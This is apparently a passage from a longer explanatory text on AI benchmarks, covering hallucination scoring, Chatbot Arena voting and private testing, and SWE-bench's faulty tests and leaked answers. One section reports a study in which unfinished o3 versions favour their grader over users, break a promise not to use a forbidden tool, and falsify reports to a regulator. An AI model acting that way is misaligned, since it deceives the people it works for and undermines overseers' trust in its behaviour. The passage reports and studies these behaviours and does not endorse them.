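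Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why models still state falsehoods with confidence after developers have tried to train them not to. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. On a test of 365 unknown birthdays, a model that guessed at random would on average get one right and 364 wrong. It would still rank above a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

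The researchers checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but such an answer might still score lower than a passable one that contained false statements. They conclude that adding a few tests for false statements won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

Grading is only part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation, because some errors arise earlier, when a model learns from a large collection of text. No pattern in that text would let a model work out a birthday that appears there only once. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about a fifth of all the birthdays wrong at that stage. Grading matters later, when further training could teach the model to decline to answer instead. They also reproduce results showing that, before reinforcement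 learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, but that they matched less closely afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers, as ATIS did. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. The researchers also say each question should state its threshold. One model can then be best at every threshold, whereas an unstated penalty favours whichever model happens to guess at the right rate.

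OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column gives a score calculated from those results by subtracting one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

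The older model, o4-mini, wins on accuracy. It would lose under any rule that charged more than about 0.04 points for a wrong answer.

### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience in November 2025 that penalizes wrong answers. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The firm also publishes a *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and unanswered questions.

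The rates below are from October and November 2026. The Gemini figures come from Artificial Analysis' benchmark page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The Claude Opus 5.5 figure comes from the firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the GPT-6.2 Astra figure comes from its November article, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
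|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |

Leading models vary so widely in how often they guess that frequent guessing can't be an unavoidable result of ability. The figures don't show how much of the difference comes from training on right-or-wrong scores, since the companies' methods differ in many other ways. But 14 months after OpenAI's researchers published their case against rewarding guesses, one of the company's best models still gave a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, on more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

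The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon had 54. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of all questions correctly and 17% wrongly, while Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers, but Carbon had the higher net score because it gave far fewer wrong ones. If the benchmark deducted less than roughly half a point for each wrong answer, Opus 5.5 would be ahead.

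A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Developers who trained for a low rate alone could produce a model that seldom answers, so the net score is the safer target. There is little sign that developers have raised the net score by training on the published questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

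### When a model learns about its grader

The summarising network learned which words raised one metric. Developers now train large language models by reinforcement learning on many tasks, each with a *grader*, an automated process that scores the output. Such training could reinforce a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, whatever the user asked for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what users want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its users.

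To test whether a model was following the grader's preferences or someone else's, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what the model took to be true. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader preferred one thing and users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy followed the grader's preference as described in its own documents, the model's behaviour depended on the grader. Stating the preference in a prompt would have been less reliable, since a capable model may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

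They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. At first the preferences concerned harmless coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the results changed comparatively little from version to version.

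The next test measured the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
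|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late version had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early version did. It would therefore probably have ranked as more honest on an honesty benchmark with an obvious grading rule, even though its honesty depended far more on the grader. A second test, in which the model came under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, produced the same pattern.

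The percentages come from unfinished versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't describe the product that OpenAI released. The rise was smaller and the evidence mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations. Later versions might also have absorbed the documents better, but then the conflicts that didn't involve the grader should have grown too.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four evaluations it wrongly showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. They further tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. For one style preference, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive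 Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that this fits Redwood's view of how strongly each model had learned to cheat.

### How far better scoring helps

One could reply that these faults come from particular scoring rules, and that developers can write better ones. The summarisation experiment supports this. The mixed version beat the imitation version on all three ROUGE measures and both human ratings, so training on a flawed metric did some good once a second goal kept the sentences readable.

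Later work replaced or supplemented ROUGE as the reward. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that ROUGE's flaws probably grow when it serves as both the reward and the test. When the reward included other metrics, human judges found the summaries significantly more relevant. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) added rewards for covering the important points and for stating only what follows logically from the source text. In a comparison of 100 samples, people preferred its summaries to an earlier model's for both relevance and readability. But the earlier model was trained without reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the new rewards from that of the training method.

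In translation, *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* proposes selecting outputs with several metrics at once, since a translation that exploits a flaw in one is less likely to score well on all of them. Using several metrics takes more computing, so the paper first filters the candidates with a metric that needs no reference translation. The whole process then takes less computing than standard selection with a single metric.

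Penalties for wrong answers also seem to work. MUC-4 penalized false entries more heavily, and precision rose without a loss of recall. On SimpleQA, the newer OpenAI model's rate of wrong answers was 49 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, while its accuracy was only 2 points lower, though the two models differ in more than their willingness to decline.

These remedies work best when developers know what the old score left out, such as readable sentences or an honest "I don't know". They are less promising against reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets the same reward as one that does what its developers intend, so further training does not favour the second. A better grader would improve the model's behaviour wherever the grader is present, or the model predicts that it is, but might not change how the model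 behaves elsewhere.

Testing whether a system has improved after being trained to raise its score requires a measure that was not used in training. Human ratings provided that test for the ROUGE-trained summaries, and they would have been a weaker check if the network had also been trained to please the raters.

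## Does ranking models by human votes restore what scores leave out?

Human raters caught the broken sentences in the ROUGE-trained summaries because they read the text instead of counting shared words. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by this kind of judgement. Researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the website in April 2023 and later renamed it LMArena, then Arena. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

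### From votes to a rating

A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asks for a comparison instead of a mark because it is hard to make so many people grade by the same standard.

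The share of votes a model wins depends partly on its opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every competitor a strength, ξ:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

A program finds the strengths that best predict all the votes together. Arena publishes them as ratings, R, on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains:

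P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

In the week to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the rankings. That 24-point gap gives Carbon about a 53% chance of winning a vote against Fable. Only 2 points separated seventh place from tenth, which gives Fable a 50.3% chance against the tenth-place model.

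The formula also compares models that voters have never seen side by side. If A beats B in 60% of votes, its odds against B are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C equally often, A's odds against C should be 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a 69% chance of winning. This assumes that the same kinds of people ask the same kinds of questions in every pairing.

### What a vote adds to an answer key

Arena needs no reference answers, so it can test models on requests with no single right answer, such as a poem or a travel plan. Visitors also keep submitting new prompts, which are harder to memorise than a fixed test set.

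The voter is usually the person who asked the question. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected over 12,000 votes on models that search the web, stresses that only this person knows the intent behind a prompt. This partly answers Sparck Jones's objection that the right summary depends on what the reader wants it for. Voters can also reward behaviour that an answer key cannot. ATIS marked any question a system asked as wrong, but an Arena visitor can prefer a model that asks which day they want to travel.

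### What one rating merges

A vote records which answer somebody preferred, but not why they preferred it or what they needed it for. Suppose 60% of voters want help with code and 40% with essays. The coders prefer System A in 70% of their votes, and the essay writers prefer System B in 80% of theirs. A then wins 50% of all votes (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%), so the systems have equal ratings even though each is better for one group. If the coders' share grew to 80%, A would win 60% of the votes and lead by 70 rating points, without any change to either system.

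A model's win rate can vary widely by topic, and the mix of prompts changes over time. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another OpenAI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations. The judge may have favoured OpenAI's model, but that would not easily explain such a large difference between topics. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

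The voters are also unrepresentative of users in general. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds that voting is voluntary, so the data reflect who chooses to vote as well as who visits the site.

A rating also can't show whether people find either answer acceptable. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. Yet among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

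Votes from the same internet address also became harsher, so new voters can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as better models appeared. They allowed for the language, type and difficulty of the prompts but did not have the prompts themselves, so harder prompts may explain some of the added harshness.

Over the same period, the models on the site improved a great deal. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 rating points. But "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total at the start and 20.6% at the end. The ratings showed the models' progress but not that visitors still rejected both answers about as often as before.

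### Do experts agree with the voters?

Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students, as experts, to rejudge a sample of battles. The students did not know which models had written the answers and spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts online.

| GPT-4-Turbo against | Voters agree with expert 1 | Voters agree with expert 2 | Experts agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
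| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The experts often disagreed because a prompt had no single right answer. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than its opponents, so agreement on closely matched models would probably be lower. In *Search Arena*, three experts agreed with users' votes on 68% of a sample of 100, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance.

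Random mistakes by voters shrink the gaps between models but don't usually change their order. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 250 points. One expert preferred it 89.4% of the time, which corresponds to about 370 points. Mistakes that consistently favour one kind of answer are more serious, because extra votes don't cancel them out.

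The data company Surge AI believes that Arena's voters choose answers that look impressive over correct ones. It disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it analysed, a far higher share than the other two studies found. But Surge AI sells human-labelled data, so it has an interest in showing that volunteers judge badly.

A small sample in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) shows that people can vote for answers that contain errors. Of 12 responses that contained factual claims, nine had at least one error, and twice a user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines, dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda, so that vote accurately recorded the user's preference but was a poor guide to which answer was true.

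### Length, formatting and accuracy

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, measured how much of a model's rating came from its style. They added four features to the Bradley-Terry formula: the length of the answers and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. With length alone, it becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γz))

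Here z is the difference in length divided by the combined length of the two answers. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a z of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The program estimates γ, the effect of length on votes, together with the models' strengths. A model that wins mainly by writing longer answers then gets a lower rating.

Length had the largest effect of the four. With this adjustment, called *style control*, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

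This shows that the ranking depended on style, but not that voters were wrong to care about it. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate this from a taste for long answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) makes the same criticism. It uses about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, which let researchers compare differently presented answers from the same model. A controlled experiment that showed people the same content with and without headings and bold text would be even more convincing.

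In July 2026, Arena tried to check accuracy more directly by having AI agents search the web to check more than 2 million claims from real conversations. About 87% of the claims from ordinary chats passed. Arena now offers a ranking in which these checks count for 25% and votes count for 75%. The checks penalize a model for false claims but not for making no checkable claims.

The factual scores were only weakly related to the ratings from votes. When Arena gave facts more weight, OpenAI's models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady. The AI fact-checkers make mistakes too, but the result suggests that votes alone leave out much about accuracy. Visitors see the combined ranking only if they switch it on.

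### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Developers can also shape a model to suit the voters. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and announced a rating of 1417 on LMArena, according to the launch text quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). The rating was for an "experimental chat version", not the version that people could download.

LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Llama 4. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its rules and added the downloadable version to the site. AiNews reports that this version ranked below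 several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta said it tried out many variants. But a developer who downloaded Maverick because of its rating got a different model from the one people had voted for. Even an honest label would have left a second problem, because a version tuned to win short anonymous comparisons may not be the one that people prefer to work with every day. LMArena later extended style control to emojis and emotional tone, in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*.

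### Private tests and unequal data

Weeks after the Maverick release, Singh and colleagues published an audit of 2 million battles involving 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the period before Llama 4's release, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. Developers could test many variants under anonymous names and publish a score only for the one they released.

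This can raise a rating even if all the variants are identical. Suppose a model's true rating is 1200 and each test has a standard error of 10 points. Three tests might give 1192, 1203 and 1211. The average is 1202, but the developer publishes 1211. The expected highest result grows with the number of tests:

| Identical variants tested | Expected highest rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
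| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |

A rival model with a true rating of 1208 that is tested only once would therefore probably rank below the best of ten copies of a weaker model. If the variants' true ratings also differ, with a standard deviation of another 10 points, the best of ten will on average score 22 points above their mean, and half of that gain will be luck, as it was with translations selected by COMET.

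Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The site's operators said in a reply published by Arena that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes the highest of several scores is exploiting that noise.

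The operators' objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, which their paper gives as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, argues that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the scores vary, and that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. In the operators' own simulation, the best of 50 identical variants gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes each. This implies a standard error of about 5 points, half the one in the example above. The operators added that the bias fades as new votes arrive after release.

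New votes remove the luck, but a developer still benefits from having chosen the variant that best suits Arena's voters. Arena's operators consider this a good thing because they think a benchmark should help developers find their best model. An early reply stressed that Arena publishes only the released model's score. Willison objected that this did not address the incentive to game the system. Hiding the other scores also prevents the public from seeing how well a company's models usually do.

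The second dispute was about data, because a developer whose model takes part in a battle can collect the prompt. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7%. Arena replied that open models had 40.9% of the battles, not the 8.8% that Singh and colleagues seemed to imply. The two sides mostly disagreed about definitions. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight ones brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6%.

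To measure how much arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of it. They tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. On ArenaHard, an AI judge compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Share of arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
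|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the gain might not carry over to the live site. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation might not hold for models trained on this kind of data.

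The MMLU results show that the extra skill did not extend to exam questions. It may still have been useful, because real people wrote the arena prompts, and a model that answers them better may well serve those people better. But the data gave an advantage to the companies that had most of it, partly because prompts recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

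Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Most of the authors worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, as they disclosed. Arena was defending its own rules. It said that any developer could run private tests and that it had helped Cohere with nine.

### Vote-based ranking in late 2026

Arena has adopted some of the critics' proposals. In its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena promises a public list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that releases a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. But developers may still test several private variants and receive the results in confidence, so Arena has not adopted the critics' main proposal, which was to publish every score.

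Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Arena therefore has a commercial interest in good relations with the kind of companies it ranks. Outsiders can check its calculations with the published code, but only on the part of the data it releases.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records many smaller corrections. Since 2025 the site has removed repeated prompts, attempts to make a model reveal its name, and votes from people whose choices look arbitrary. In May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so it adjusted the ratings for both biases.

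Separate rankings restore some of the information about purpose. In November 2025 Arena introduced a leaderboard for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts, and eight for occupational fields, including software, medicine, and law and government. The occupational leaderboards group prompts by subject, whatever the voter's profession, so a high rating in medicine may come from patients who liked an explanation rather than doctors who checked it.

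Specialist arenas choose their voters instead. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected over 6,000 votes on research proposals from 105 active researchers, who did not know which system had written each one. *DSArena* (2026) gathered 2,038 votes on data-analysis agents and studied the reasons behind people's choices, which ordinary Arena votes don't record. Such votes are expensive, but AI judges are not yet a good replacement. In *Ideation Arena*, 14 AI judges matched the researchers' overall preferences only 60% to 73% of the time. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges pick their own responses 70% more often than people pick them.

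For longer tasks, Arena no longer relies on votes alone. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, also tracks what happens while people work with a model, such as whether they download its files, complain or have to correct it. These measures need checking too. One of them, steerability, at first measured only how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit and one that was right the first time earned none. Arena changed the formula in September.

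## Do higher scores today mean more useful work?

Arena's votes don't show whether the preferred answer saved anyone work. Finding out whether higher scores mean more useful systems requires measuring the same systems on both a benchmark and work that people need done. The ATIS organisers hoped to make this comparison in 1992 but could not. Researchers have since made it for software, and others have graded AI systems directly on freelance projects and office work.

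### The assumptions behind a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare benchmarks with psychological tests. An employer who chooses staff by an intelligence test has to assume a good deal more than the number of right answers shows. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's notation, M is the measured score, I is the claim that somebody wants to draw from it, and A is the set of assumptions that connects them:

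M ∧ A → I

The score and the assumptions together imply the claim. King described validity as a property of the measure, but Freiesleben and Zezulka treat it as a property of the claim. They recommend four steps, borrowed from educational and psychological testing: state the claim exactly, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each, and narrow the claim to fit the evidence.

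The narrowest claim a benchmark score can support is that a system will do about as well on new items of the same kind. This holds if the test items are independent of the system, come at random from the same population as the new items, and are numerous enough. Most people want to draw broader conclusions. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems sort pictures into fixed categories. To conclude from rising ImageNet scores that the field is getting better at classifying images, researchers also need evidence that the gains carry over to other collections of pictures and that the benchmark's task fairly represents image classification in general.

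Interpreting a low score also requires assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a sociology benchmark, every model predicted young people's life outcomes poorly, and researchers asked whether such outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. To conclude that they are, the researchers would first have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as too few cases or missing information.

### How SWE-bench scores a change

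Software is a good place to test such assumptions because programmers already have a way to decide whether work is acceptable. On GitHub, a website for sharing code, people report a project's faults as *issues*. A programmer submits a fix as a *pull request*, and a *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to *merge* it (add it to the official code).

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, reuses this history. Each problem pairs an issue from one of 12 projects written in Python with the pull request that resolved it. A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other set already passed and is run again to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The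 model gets credit only if every test passes. In principle, this avoids a weakness of BLEU, because a working solution doesn't have to resemble the reference answer.

Some of the original problems were unfair or impossible, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and published the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon began quoting scores on it whenever they released a leading model.

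A 60% score might seem to mean that a model can resolve 60% of the issues in real open-source projects. That claim requires at least three assumptions:

- The model did not learn the answers during training.
- The tests accept correct changes and reject faulty ones.
- Maintainers would merge a change that passes the tests.

### Faulty tests

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

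The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In one problem, a tool had to read Python's type labels when drawing diagrams. The original programmer had written a function named "get_annotation", and the tests tried to load a function with that name, so a model that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the problem didn't mention. One pull request had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, but the problem described only one, and models that fixed it correctly failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

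OpenAI chose these problems because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the 500. If no model could pass those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. Its review, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

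### Leaked answers

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data include test problems or their answers. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its issues and fixes are public and many companies train models on public code.

OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter named "edit_only", which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that such a parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software, information it could have learned from the release notes. On a test of 500 tasks, 31 are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. OpenAI does not establish that memory explains all 31 successes, and some may have been good guesses.

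To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the official fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A separate model judged how much each reply revealed, and for the worst cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three tested models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Given only a problem's identification code, Gemini produced the new line of code and its position in the file.

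This breaks the condition that test items be independent of the system. But OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model remembered, so we can't tell from the experiment how much contamination raised the scores. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to abandon the benchmark, since Anthropic's models had led on it for most of its history. The evidence is still convincing because it includes OpenAI's own model and examples that readers can compare with the original fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

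OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts that advice. The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then ran a similar audit, in which an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, while a panel of human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

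If so, a model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%. A score of 80.3% must include successes on at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these successes occurred because the tests accepted incomplete work. The human reviewers thought this was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents thought so in 4.1%. In other cases, a model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Because the faults can both raise and lower scores, nobody can correct a published score by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

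### Would maintainers merge the changes?

Even accurate tests may leave out something a project needs. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines the third assumption. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, paid four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review 296 changes written by five models from 2024 and 2025. Most of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

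METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers would merge a model's changes for 34% of the issues, the model's adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than from the tests, compared with 35 points without it. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency. Some rejected changes were untidy or did not follow the project's conventions. Others had faults that the tests did not detect, such as breaking unrelated code or not properly fixing the issue.

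The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% is based on 47 human changes and has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's margins of error do not include. The conditions also differed from normal work in ways that could help or hurt the models. The maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks, but they also ignored missing tests, which they would usually require. Most importantly, each model had one attempt, while a human programmer normally revises a change after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not produce mergeable work, and expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems.

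The models improved by the maintainers' standard as well as by the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although more of its passing changes failed to fix the issue properly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's advantage over Claude 4 Opus was mostly in the quality of its code, which the tests did not measure. METR estimates that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the leading model at its release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

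An earlier METR study found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The best models at the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so a score near 50% did not guarantee a benefit to users. But the models in both studies are now old, and METR warns that newer ones might give different results.

### Grading by maintainers' standards

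The coding company Cognition tried to build the maintainers' judgement into the benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks from their own code, spending more than 40 hours on each. They also listed the criteria a change has to meet. Some are *blockers*, and failing one would stop a merge. Others concern style or readability and only affect the score.

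FrontierCode uses ordinary tests to check whether the change works. It also requires the model's own tests to fail on the original, faulty code, since a test that passes there would not have caught the fault. A program checks that the change has not touched files it should leave alone, and a language model judges whether the code follows the project's conventions. Another language model can adapt the tests to the names a solution uses, so that a correct solution does not fail because of a name, as in the "get_annotation" case.

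Each author then tried to cheat the task with a deliberately bad solution, and checked whether a good solution unlike the expected one passed. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts faulty work 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro.

One task shows what such a benchmark can detect. A maintainer wanted a new function to print every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text, so an ordinary test would pass. But if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would be separated from the rest. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the model got zero for the task. Another maintainer might have merged the change and asked for a correction later, so some of the reviewers' inconsistency that METR measured is probably written into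 this benchmark's criteria, where it is harder to see.

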